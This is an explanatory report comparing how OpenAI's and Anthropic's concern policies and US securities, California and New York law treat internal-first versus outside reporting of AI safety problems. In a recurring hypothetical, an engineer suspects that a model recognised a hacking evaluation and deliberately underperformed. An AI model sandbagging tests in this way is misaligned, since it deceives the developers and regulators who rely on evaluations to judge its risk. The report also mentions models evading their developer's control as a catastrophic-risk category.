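# Internal-first and parallel outside reporting in AI company concern policies

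## The question and the routes a report can take

A concern policy is a company's written rules on how staff may report suspected wrongdoing or safety problems and how the company handles those reports. At companies that develop advanced AI, the policy has to specify whether employees should use an internal channel (a manager, a compliance team, a hotline or the board) before they contact anyone outside, or whether the choice is theirs. Outside contacts could include regulators, government institutes that test AI, private evaluators and journalists.

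According to Transformer's December 2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, executives fear that staff will release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing, but reports from staff may be the only way for regulators and the public to learn whether a company follows its voluntary safety standards.

Suppose an engineer works for a developer whose published rules require a test of every new model's hacking ability before release. Two days after the company releases a model, she finds no results for that test in the release records. A colleague thinks the team ran out of time, but the team may have filed the results under the model's working name or carried them over from a nearly identical earlier version. Customers are already using the model, and if it is better at hacking than the company realizes, a slow answer could lead to harm. She has to decide whom to tell, and her employer may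 have a rule about whom she tells first.

### Safety frameworks

The engineer suspects a breach of her company's safety framework, the published commitments a developer makes on testing its models and limiting severe risks from them. Most frameworks work in roughly the same way. The developer names the dangers it worries about and describes the capability level at which each becomes serious. It then commits to testing which level a model has reached and to safeguards for each level.

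OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over a model. OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability for each except harmful manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. A model reaches the top cyber tier if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Models go through a set of evaluations before deployment. If the remaining risk is higher than OpenAI accepts, the company does not deploy the model until it has added enough protection. The engineer's missing test would be one of those evaluations.

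Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI. Maginative's *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53* reports that 16 companies formally committed to publishing frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

None of this was law. A company wrote its own rules, judged its own compliance and could change the rules when it liked. Anthropic still calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) voluntary, and the policy's changelog lists nine versions in under three years. A developer that skipped a promised test broke its word but generally committed no offence. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) used almost exactly the engineer's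 situation as an example. They wrote that releasing a model without following the company's own safety protocol may clearly pose a risk yet violate no existing law. Many whistleblower protections cover only reports of lawbreaking, so an employee who reported such a release might not be protected.

Since the start of 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill puts the penalty for failing to comply at up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Anthropic notes that New York and the European Union have also begun to require published frameworks. The Californian law leaves the framework's content largely to the developer. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, quotes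 Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project: "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

The engineer's company may have two frameworks. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document and meets SB 53 with a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI also has two, the older Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework. So a skipped test could be a broken promise or a breach of state law, depending on which document contains the commitment.

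The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing models without assigning the risk tiers in its legally required framework. Forlini reports that OpenAI had assessed recent models under the Preparedness Framework, and the company said it was confident that it complied with the law.

### Three kinds of concern

A concern can be about a breach of law, a breach of the company's own commitments, or a danger that breaks no rule. OpenAI (2026) makes much the same distinction when it says that its policy protects staff who raise issues about "AI safety, applicable laws, or company policies".

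If the engineer is right about the facts, the missing test at least breaches a commitment, and in California it may also break the law. Some dangers, however, break no rule. Suppose the team had run the hacking test and the model had scored safely below the framework's threshold, but the engineer read the logs and suspected that the model had recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. The framework requires a score below the threshold, so the company would have complied, though she might be more worried than she was about the missing results.

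Concerns of this sort started the public debate. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. California's SB 53 partly closes that gap by requiring large developers to provide an anonymous internal process for reporting violations of the Act and activities that present a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A suspicion about unusual logs might be too vague to qualify.

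An employee often can't tell at first which kind of concern she has. In OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), for instance, an intentional violation of the company's AI safety policies counts as misconduct, while noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework appears in a separate list of AI safety concerns. The engineer doesn't know whether anyone skipped the test on purpose.

### Who can receive the report

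Her manager is the closest person she can report to and the one most able to fix the problem quickly. A manager can find out within an hour whether the results exist and can ask the testing team to run the evaluation that afternoon. But the manager may be the person who approved the release without the evaluation.

A compliance team can investigate a report by collecting the release records and interviewing the people who signed off. It usually has no authority over the model, but it can pass its findings to someone who has. Some developers give the job to a specialised officer. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer receives reports of possible noncompliance and also approves relevant deployment decisions. Staff can choose another recipient, and when a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

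The board can overrule the managers. Directors can demand documents, ask for a delay or replace the people responsible. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows the company's governance, quotes committee member Zico Kolter about two occasions when the committee formally requested a delay to a model. The committee had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review.

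Among recipients outside the company, only an outside authority can compel the company to act. Outside authorities are government bodies entitled to receive reports, such as a regulator, an attorney general or a legislature, and their powers differ considerably. An attorney general can subpoena documents, sue, and ask a court for penalties or an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, shows these powers in use. It concerns a cyberattack by AI agents that the company was testing, and alleges, among other things, that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. The suit relies on California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, so a broken commitment can become part of a legal case even where no statute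 specifically requires the company to keep it. Using these powers can be difficult, and the attorney general says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little beyond public information and redacted messages.

A safety institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, is a government body that tests and studies advanced AI, usually without power to enforce rules. Its strength is expertise, so if it had access to the model, its staff could run the missing hacking test themselves and tell the company, or another part of government, what they found. They could advise withdrawing the model but normally couldn't order it.

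An outside evaluator, a private organisation that tests models or reviews safety practices, can also advise and may be able to publish. How much it can do depends heavily on the developer, which controls access to unreleased models and internal records. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek input from independent experts when it assesses a model. Anthropic provides for outside reviews of some of its risk reports and lets the reviewers publish their criticisms if they disclose no confidential information. If an evaluator already had a contract with the engineer's company, it would know whom to ask about the missing test; otherwise it might have only her account.

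A news story can alert customers, investors and lawmakers who would otherwise never have heard of the problem, though a journalist can't order a test and would probably need help to understand the results. Giving information to campaign groups or posting it online has a similar effect, and all three routes count as public disclosure. Publicity can change a company's behaviour without a legal order. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI backed down in response to media coverage in 2024, after Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company.

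The company will usually have to fix the problem itself, whoever hears about it first, because its staff run the model and can take it down. An outsider adds pressure, expertise or an audience.

### Rules about order

A company can try to control the order of internal and outside reports more or less strictly. An internal-first rule requires staff to report inside the company before they report outside it. The strictest version, an exhaustion requirement, also makes them wait until every internal step is finished. A duty to notify the employer is looser, since it lets staff go straight to an outsider as long as they tell the company they are doing so. An internal-first preference is only a request, with no penalty for ignoring it. Parallel reporting lets staff report outside before, during or instead of reporting internally.

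Suppose the engineer wants to write to the attorney general about the missing test. Each rule gives her a different instruction.

| Rule | When she may write | If she writes without telling the company |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion requirement | After her manager, compliance and any appeal to the board have all finished with the matter | She breaks the rule |
| Simple internal-first rule | Once she has made an internal report, even if nobody has answered it | She breaks the rule |
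| Duty to notify | At any time, if she tells the company | She breaks the rule |
| Internal-first preference | At any time, though the company asks her to come to it first | She disappoints her employer, which may not penalise her |
| Parallel reporting | At any time | Nothing follows |

Actual rules can fall between the rows. A company might require an internal report and then a two-week wait, which is stricter than a simple internal-first rule but doesn't make the engineer wait for an open-ended investigation to finish. The last two rows also overlap, because a company can let staff report outside freely and still say which route it would like them to try first. The engineer then has the same options under both rows, and any difference depends on how much weight she thinks the request carries.

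A company can also set different rules for different recipients. It could allow parallel reporting to the attorney general, require an internal report before any contact with an evaluator, and ban contact with the press. Someone who favours "internal first" may have only journalists in mind while an opponent is thinking of regulators, so they may disagree less than they think.

### Forbidden, discouraged and unprotected

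A policy forbids a report when the company can discipline someone for making it. It discourages a report when it directs staff elsewhere without threatening a penalty. A report is unprotected when neither the law nor a company promise shields the person who makes it from retaliation. Retaliation is any harm done to a worker because of a report, from dismissal to exclusion from meetings. A protected disclosure is one for which the law forbids the employer to punish the worker who makes it.

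A single document can contain all of these. OpenAI, for example, classifies media leaks as misconduct and strongly encourages staff to use internal channels, but lets them go to outside authorities. It also warns staff in the EU that public disclosure may not be protected outside limited circumstances.

Most of the dispute is about policies that discourage outside reporting and the lack of protection for employees who do it. Legislators have already restricted outright bans on many reports to government. SB 53, for example, bars frontier developers from adopting policies that prevent covered employees from making certain disclosures to the attorney general or a federal authority. But suppose the engineer takes her worry about the odd logs to a safety institute, without sharing confidential material, and no statute covers her report. Her company's policy asks staff to go to compliance first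 but doesn't forbid what she did. If her manager stops inviting her to release meetings a month later, she may have no legal claim, even though she broke no rule.

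## What developers' policies say about the order of reports

OpenAI and Anthropic both want staff to raise concerns internally first, but neither requires them to do so before reporting a possible breach of law to government. Their policies are less clear about reports to other recipients and about dangers that break no law, and the two companies differ on these points.

### OpenAI's policy

In its Raising Concerns Policy, dated 12 January 2026, OpenAI strongly encourages staff to use internal channels so that the company can understand problems early and learn from them. It then tells them that they are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority". They don't need to notify OpenAI in advance, and the company promises not to retaliate if they report in good faith.

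If the engineer with the missing hacking test worked at OpenAI, she could write to the attorney general today without telling her manager. The sentence about notice matters because if she had to notify the company, she could still write today, but her managers would know about the letter before anyone in government had read it.

OpenAI also expects staff to tell the company about suspected misconduct, but this expectation doesn't require them to do so before reporting outside the company. The engineer could write to the attorney general on Monday and to Compliance on Thursday. OpenAI sets no date for the internal report and doesn't list failure to make one among its examples of misconduct.

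Staff may report "concerns" outside the company, and these include dangers as well as breaches of rules. OpenAI defines an AI safety concern as a good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, third parties or society, and gives unsafe model behaviour as an example. The engineer's other worry, that a model recognised a test and deliberately underperformed, would easily meet this definition. OpenAI also points staff to the California Attorney General's hotline for reporting both "potentially catastrophic safety issues" and violations of SB 53 by the company.

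For safety concerns, though, OpenAI does suggest something like an order. It writes that staff can often raise these concerns best in the normal course of research, product development and launches, because people need a lot of context to evaluate them. It asks staff to escalate concerns that discussion and collaboration are not addressing. It then defines good faith, the condition for protection, as a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern "needs to be further addressed". A strict reader could take "further" to mean that somebody, presumably inside the company, must have already addressed the concern before an outside report qualifies. That reading doesn't fit well with "always free", and OpenAI probably didn't intend it, but an employee deciding whether to risk her job might reasonably want "further" removed.

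The engineer might also wonder what counts as a penalty. OpenAI defines retaliation broadly enough to include a pattern of isolating someone who raised a concern, but it excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Some exclusion is necessary, or nobody who had ever filed a report could receive a poor review, but this one leaves some cases unclear. A manager who told the engineer that she had shown bad judgment by bypassing her team could describe this as honest feedback. If her next rating fell, she would have to argue that the report was the reason.

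### Who counts as an outside authority

OpenAI's promise covers reports to outside authorities. The company gives as examples Congress and the federal agencies for workplace discrimination, labour relations and securities, and it also includes any national, state or local body that enforces laws or is legally authorised to receive reports. A country appendix names some local authorities. For example, staff in Ireland can go to the Protected Disclosures Commissioner, and staff in the United Arab Emirates can go to the police or the labour ministry, again without telling OpenAI first. The appendix has no entry for Britain, so staff there have only the general definition.

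The policy doesn't settle whether a safety institute fits that definition. The UK's AI Security Institute doesn't enforce laws, so it would qualify only if a law authorised it to receive reports. An engineer who wanted its help with the odd logs would have to ask a lawyer whether it qualifies, or ask OpenAI's own compliance team, which would be awkward.

An outside evaluator is private, so it clearly doesn't fit. OpenAI gives staff no express permission to take a concern to one, and it treats unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties as misconduct. Some safety researchers talk to evaluators every week as part of their jobs, and the policy has no test for when that work becomes an outside report. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, asked the company to set out how employees may work with external safety organisations.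 OpenAI had dismissed them a week earlier. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said it did so because they had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information".

### The press and the public

OpenAI is stricter about the press, and treats a media leak as misconduct even if the person reported the concern internally first. In the statement it published with the policy, OpenAI distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. It cited the importance of its technology to national security and kept the ban on current and former employees revealing them, subject to their right to make protected disclosures.

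The ban concerns confidential information, so an employee who told a reporter only that she thought the company was releasing models too quickly would not obviously break it. It is less clear whether OpenAI would protect her. The company promises in general terms not to retaliate against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, but the only outside reports it mentions are those made to authorities. It would also be difficult to interest a journalist in a missing hacking test without revealing something confidential.

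OpenAI connects public disclosure to an earlier report only in its EU appendix. It says the law there may protect someone who goes public after reporting internally, to an authority, or both, if nobody took appropriate action in time. An internal report isn't required, because a report to an authority alone is enough. OpenAI also describes cases that need no earlier report, such as an imminent danger to the public interest or a reasonable fear that evidence would disappear.

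### Contract workers

The only explicit instruction in OpenAI's policy to report somewhere "first" is in a footnote for its extended workforce, the company's term for people who work on its projects but have another employer, such as a staffing firm. OpenAI tells them to report to that employer first if the concern does not involve OpenAI employees and is not an emergency. The employer then informs OpenAI "as appropriate".

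Suppose a staffing firm supplies OpenAI with people to grade a model's answers to dangerous questions, and one grader notices that a colleague from the same firm is filling in scores without reading the answers. No OpenAI employee is involved and nobody is in immediate danger, so the grader should report it to the firm. If an OpenAI manager had told the colleague to do it, the grader could report it directly to OpenAI.

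The instruction concerns which of the two companies a worker tells first. OpenAI attached the footnote to its sentence about reporting misconduct to the company, and its separate promise about outside authorities covers all its personnel, including the extended workforce. So OpenAI's policies seem to leave the grader free to contact a regulator at any time. However, OpenAI notes that the staffing firm's own code of conduct may govern these workers instead of, or as well as, OpenAI's policies, and that code could contain a stricter rule.

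The footnote also adds a step to the reporting process. A firm that depends on OpenAI for business has a reason to settle the matter quietly, and OpenAI lets the firm judge what to pass on. The people deciding whether a model is safe might never hear about the faked scores, even though the scores could affect their decision.

### What OpenAI changed after October 2024

In the October 2024 version of its policy, OpenAI expressed no preference for internal reports over outside ones. It told staff to raise concerns in whatever way they found most comfortable, listed some internal channels, and wrote that it "does not prohibit anyone" from going to government agencies that enforce laws. The explicit preference therefore dates from the 2026 revision, which also contains the company's clearest statement that staff may ignore that preference.

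Most of the other changes make outside reporting easier. OpenAI replaced "does not prohibit" with "always free", added the sentence about advance notice, and expressly promised protection for people who go to an authority. The older text covered only agencies that enforce laws, which left it unclear in 2025 whether a staff member could brief a senator's office. The newer text includes Congress and bodies that the law authorises to receive reports.

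The older text was also narrower about safety. OpenAI counted a safety matter as reportable misconduct if it involved a violation of law or company policy. It treated complaints about research plans and product launches as disagreements over business decisions and sent them to the teams responsible for those plans and launches. The engineer's suspicion about the test logs would probably have gone to the people who ran the test. OpenAI also asked staff not to investigate on their own, a request that doesn't appear in the 2026 text. An employee who can't investigate first has to choose where to report while she knows very little.

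A change in how OpenAI treats documents may point the other way. In 2024 it expressly left staff free to "provide documents or other information" to agencies. In 2026 it mentions only reporting concerns, and it treats removing documents from its systems as theft "unless protected by law". The engineer may still be entitled to send the release records to the attorney general, but she would now have to learn that from the law rather than from her employer.

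AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, had sent OpenAI its findings on the older policy, and the company replied that it was already reworking the text. AIWI welcomed the separate category for safety concerns. It also thought that giving the compliance team the central role partly addressed its worry that the legal team's involvement could create a conflict of interest. A company has a stronger argument for asking staff to come to it first if the people who open the reports don't also defend it in court. OpenAI does not appear to have revised the policy since January 2026.

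### Anthropic's policies

Anthropic published its rules later than OpenAI did. In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, surveyed companies about their whistleblowing policies. Anthropic answered that it had a non-public policy and expected to share more soon, according to the institute's *FLI Index 2025 Winter Anthropic* (2025). The institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) reports that Anthropic also privately shared some details with the institute, including that the policy protected external reporting.

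In December 2025 Anthropic published a policy on noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy and on retaliation, and revised it in February 2026. In the policy, the company says it hopes staff will "come to us first", and it permits them to report potential violations of law to government without authorisation. Like OpenAI, Anthropic leaves staff free to disregard its request, but OpenAI's staff may take "concerns" to an authority, whereas Anthropic's permission is for potential violations of law.

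The difference may not matter for the missing hacking test. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a web page about its safety practices, lists hacking among the risks covered by the company's Frontier Compliance Framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow. A skipped test could therefore be a potential violation of law, and because the violation need only be potential, the engineer wouldn't have to prove it before writing to the attorney general. Her internal route is less clear. According to the same page, the thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy cover biological and chemical weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but not hacking. The missing test might therefore fall outside a reporting policy that deals with breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

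A purely voluntary commitment gives the opposite result. Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models with some passages removed. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of July 2026, it promises an outside review whenever a report covers highly capable models and the removals are too extensive for a reader to judge the risk. The company notes that many employees will see the full text and can raise concerns if they think the public version has lost too much. If an employee thinks it has, but her managers disagree and skip the review, she can report a breach of the policy internally. But if no law requires the review, the permission to go to government doesn't cover her complaint.

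The suspicious logs fall into the same gap, which may be wider in their case because they may show neither a violation of law nor a broken commitment. An OpenAI employee with the same suspicion is permitted to report it to a government body that meets the definition, if she can find one. An Anthropic employee would have to guess from her confidentiality agreement whether she could report it outside the company.

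There is a case for drawing the line where Anthropic does, because a government body has a clear job to do when a company breaks the law, and its staff know what evidence they need. It's less clear what an official should do with a report that a company has broken its own promise or worried one of its researchers. Still, OpenAI has managed to write a broader permission, and the people who signed the 2024 open letter would have needed one. Anthropic's wording doesn't forbid reports about broken promises or researchers' worries, but it gives employees no assurance about them.

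Anthropic's wider Safety and Compliance Reporting policy might fill the gap. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) pointed out that the company had released only part of its reporting rules. Until Anthropic publishes the wider policy, outsiders can't tell whether it gives staff a broader permission.

The company's public summary is less informative than the policy. On the hub, which it updated in July 2026, Anthropic describes three internal routes under a heading about whistleblowing: a system for emergencies involving harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The page does not mention that employees can also go to a regulator.

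Anthropic promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to impose non-disparagement terms, which are contractual promises not to criticise the company, in a way that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. OpenAI's reporting policy has no such promise. Anthropic's promise covers job candidates and current and former employees, and anyone who has signed a non-disparagement clause may reveal that it exists. The promise does not require people to complain internally before speaking out. However, confidentiality terms can still stop an employee from disclosing company secrets, even when they are the evidence for her criticism.

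### The two companies compared

The table shows how each company treats a report made to the named recipient without an earlier internal report. "Free" means the company expressly permits it, and "silent" means the company neither clearly permits nor clearly forbids it. For Anthropic, the last two rows are based on the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Transparency Hub.

| Recipient | OpenAI | Anthropic |
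|---|---|---|
| Internal channel | Preferred; required for some contract workers' concerns, which go to their own employer first | Preferred |
| Outside authority, possible breach of law | Free | Free |
| Outside authority, danger that breaks no law | Free | Silent |
| Safety institute | Free if the law authorises it to receive reports; otherwise silent | Probably free for a possible breach of law; otherwise silent |
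| Outside evaluator | Silent; forbidden if the report discloses confidential information without authorisation | Silent |
| Press and public | Forbidden for leaks of confidential information; otherwise silent | Silent on order; no non-disparagement terms that discourage safety concerns |

Neither company requires its own employees to report internally before going to any of these outsiders. OpenAI's prohibitions on disclosure depend on what the employee reveals and to whom, so reporting internally first would not make a forbidden disclosure permissible. Neither company has published a rule that would, for example, let employees contact an evaluator after giving Compliance a month to respond.

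What the policies leave out matters most to someone who has a safety concern but no clear breach of law to report. That person may want technical help more than enforcement, and the companies offer the least guidance about the organisations best able to provide it.

### Other developers

The wording of OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies isn't evidence of what order of reports other developers ask for. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of whistleblowing transparency covered eight developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Other developers include Microsoft and the French company Mistral.

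The relevant rule may also be in a document that has little to do with AI. Google, Meta and Microsoft have codes of conduct for their whole workforces, so a researcher testing a model there may work under the same reporting clause as someone selling advertising. Such a clause might tell her clearly how to report fraud or harassment but not whether a model that seems to be hiding its abilities counts as a violation.

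## What United States law lets a company require

Several American laws govern whether a company can insist on hearing about a problem first, and the answer depends on the subject of the report, who receives it, and which state's law governs the employee's contract. A company can't make staff ask permission before they contact the Securities and Exchange Commission. In California, it can't block reports to the government about suspected lawbreaking. In New York, it can sometimes punish an employee who goes to the government without telling a supervisor first.

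### Reports to the securities regulator

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the federal laws on selling shares and informing investors. Its Rule 21F-17, which the eCFR publishes as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, forbids any person to "impede" someone from communicating directly with the agency's staff about a possible violation. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement counts as impeding, with an exception for certain information about the legal representation of a client. The rule applies to any "person", so it also covers companies without publicly traded shares.

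The SEC first penalised a company for restrictive wording in April 2015. KBR, a Houston engineering firm, had made witnesses in some internal investigations sign a confidentiality statement. WilmerHale's *SEC Applies Whistleblower Interference Rule to Corporate Confidentiality Requirement* quotes the statement, which barred witnesses from discussing the interview or its subject "without the prior authorization of the Law Department" and warned that they could lose their jobs if they did. KBR paid $130,000 to settle, without admitting or denying the charge.

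The SEC (2015) said it knew of no case in which KBR had stopped anyone from contacting the agency. WilmerHale adds that KBR had been using the form since long before the rule existed. So a company can break the rule with a standard form that it has never used against a whistleblower.

KBR's clause was harsher than a simple internal-first rule, because a company that has to give permission can refuse it. Under a simple internal-first rule, an employee could email her manager and write to the SEC a minute later. It's less obvious that this rule impedes reporting, but the SEC would probably object to it. Its enforcement director at the time faulted KBR for imposing "pre-notification requirements". Covington's *SEC Order May Impact Employee Confidentiality Obligations* (2015) reports that the agency cited with approval KBR's replacement clause, which lets staff report without authorisation and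 without notifying the company. The case was settled, so a court could still decide that a duty to copy in Compliance doesn't impede reporting, but a company that wanted such a duty would have to be willing to argue this against the SEC.

The rule doesn't forbid a company from asking staff to raise concerns internally first, although in 2011 the SEC refused to make an internal report a condition of its whistleblower awards.

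The rule's main limit is that it covers only possible securities violations. A missing hacking test isn't one in itself, but it might become one if the company had told investors that it tests every model before release. The engineer would then have a reason to write to the SEC.

### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI

In 2024, whistleblowers from OpenAI asked the SEC to apply the rule to the company. Senator Charles Grassley described their complaint about "illegally restrictive" non-disclosure agreements, and their 1 July letter to the agency's chair, in a letter to OpenAI that August. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI required its consent before anyone gave confidential information to federal authorities, a requirement close to KBR's. They also objected to non-disparagement clauses with no exception for reports to the SEC, and to terms that made staff give up the agency's payments for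 successful tips.

Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI whether it had removed the restrictive terms, how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023, and whether the company had allowed each disclosure. He requested answers by 15 August. The figures could have shown whether a consent requirement had ever held up a report, but they do not appear to be public.

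The SEC doesn't appear to have announced a penalty or any other outcome. OpenAI did change its public position in its October 2024 policy. The complaint may have contributed to this, but the company was also under pressure from the press and from the staff who signed the open letter in June.

### California

California has two relevant laws. The older one, Labor Code section 1102.5, applies to every industry. Under it, an employer may not "make, adopt, or enforce" a rule that prevents an employee from disclosing information to a government agency if she has reasonable cause to believe the information reveals a violation of law. The section gives the same protection to reports made to a manager, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem (Counsel Stack, *Cal. Labor Code § 1102.5*).

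An exhaustion requirement would clearly break this law. A simple internal-first rule almost certainly breaks it too, even if it delays the outside report only by the time it takes to send an email. A duty to notify is harder to classify because the employee can still report outside at any time, and the law's "prevent" is stronger than the SEC's "impede". But to enforce the duty, the company would have to discipline an employee who didn't notify it. Since California also forbids retaliation for the disclosure itself, the company would need to persuade a court that it had punished her for failing to notify it rather than for reporting to the attorney general. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, concludes that whistleblowers in California are free to choose internal or external channels.

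Because section 1102.5 covers only violations of law, it didn't help much with AI safety until the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) made some developers' safety frameworks binding. If a developer with annual revenue above $500 million now skips a test it committed to in its SB 53 framework, any employee, whatever her job, can report the violation under section 1102.5.

The same applies to SB 53's other duties. For example, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, and their results, by the time it deploys a new model. It must not make materially false statements about whether it follows its framework, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. An employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has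 violated any of these duties can report the violation.

SB 53 also protects some reports about dangers that break no law, but only if they come from a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI finds this definition unclear. Critical safety incidents include some thefts of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so everyone who works on information security might be covered. A narrow reading would cover only a few members of the safety team, and a court may have to decide which reading is right.

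The danger also has to be large. It must be "specific and substantial" and result from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
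- by carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

This definition leaves out a danger that many frameworks treat as central. If a model could help a criminal gang shut down a hospital network, the risk wouldn't qualify, however many patients might die, because the gang would be directing the attack. LawAI also points out that a model could endanger hundreds of people in separate incidents without meeting the definition.

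A covered employee can report a qualifying danger to the attorney general, a "federal authority", someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct it. The Legislature didn't define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress. The Office of Emergency Services isn't on the list, although any employee can report a violation of law to it because it is a government agency. SB 53 doesn't expressly protect reports to the press or a private evaluator.

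SB 53 bars frontier developers from using rules, policies or contracts to prevent these reports. A company therefore can't put an internal-first rule in a severance agreement if the law would forbid it in the staff handbook. Developers must also tell covered employees about their rights, either by a notice in the workplace or in writing every year.

A company can still prefer internal reports, and SB 53 has provisions meant to make them more attractive. When a covered employee uses the anonymous internal process, the company must send her a monthly update and share reports and responses every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. However, LawAI notes that an employee may use the process if she believes her report in good faith, while the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. If she had a sincere but poorly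 supported suspicion and the company worked out who she was, she might have no claim under SB 53.

An employee who does have a claim is in a fairly strong position. Once she shows that her report contributed to the company's action against her, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons anyway. The court can order temporary relief during the case. The state's fine is at most $10,000 per violation, which LawAI considers far too small to deter a company with revenue above $500 million. The threat of a private lawsuit therefore probably matters more. LawAI adds that contractors generally have neither protection, even though AI companies often hire them to look for dangerous behaviour in models.

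### New York

New York gives more people the right to report more kinds of danger, but often makes them tell their employer first. Labor Law section 740, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* (New York State Senate text), covers former employees and individual contractors as well as current staff. They can report a violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", with no minimum number of deaths. They can report to public bodies including agencies, courts, prosecutors and members of Congress.

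An employee who goes to a public body is protected only if she has first made a good-faith effort to bring the matter to a supervisor's attention and then given the employer a reasonable opportunity to correct it.

This allows a company to enforce a simple internal-first rule in many cases. If an employee wrote to a state agency without telling anyone at work, and no exception or other law protected her, the company could discipline her. But it couldn't enforce an exhaustion requirement indefinitely. Once the employer has had a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem, she is protected if she goes to the agency, even if Compliance is still interviewing people. The section doesn't set a number of days for a reasonable opportunity.

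She doesn't have to notify the employer in any of these five situations:

- There is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety.
- She reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence or other concealment.
- The activity could reasonably be expected to endanger the welfare of a minor.
- She reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would result in physical harm to her or someone else.
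- She reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows about the activity and won't correct it.

The first exception applies where there "is" an imminent danger. Unlike most of the others, it doesn't mention what the employee reasonably believes. If an engineer bypassed her manager because she thought a model was about to cause serious harm, and tests later showed that it couldn't, the company could argue that the exception had never applied.

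The notice condition is also limited to information that an employee takes to a public body herself. She can answer questions from a public body that is already investigating, or refuse to take part in the activity, without notifying anyone. By prompting an investigation, one employee's report could therefore make it easier for her colleagues to talk.

A report to a company hotline may not count as a report to a supervisor under Section 740, which defines a supervisor as someone who can direct the employee's work or who has managerial authority to correct the violation. A compliance officer who can investigate but can't change anything may not qualify. An employee who reports anonymously might also struggle to prove later that the report was hers. An email to her manager would be better evidence, but it would reveal her identity.

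New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Section 740 treats any enacted state statute as law, so it should protect someone who reports a breach of the RAISE Act, subject to the notice condition. A Californian who reported a similar breach of SB 53 to the attorney general wouldn't have to tell her employer first. Section 740 leaves rights under other laws intact, so a New York employee could still rely on a broader protection if she had one.

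### Why it can pay to go outside early

Section 740 can deny protection to an employee who didn't tell her company, but under federal securities law she can lose protection by telling only her company. The Supreme Court established this in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice-president at a company that owns data centres, told senior managers about suspected securities violations. The company dismissed him, and he sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010. The Court ruled unanimously that he couldn't use the Act's remedy for retaliation, because Congress had defined a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the SEC and he hadn't contacted the SEC before he lost his job.

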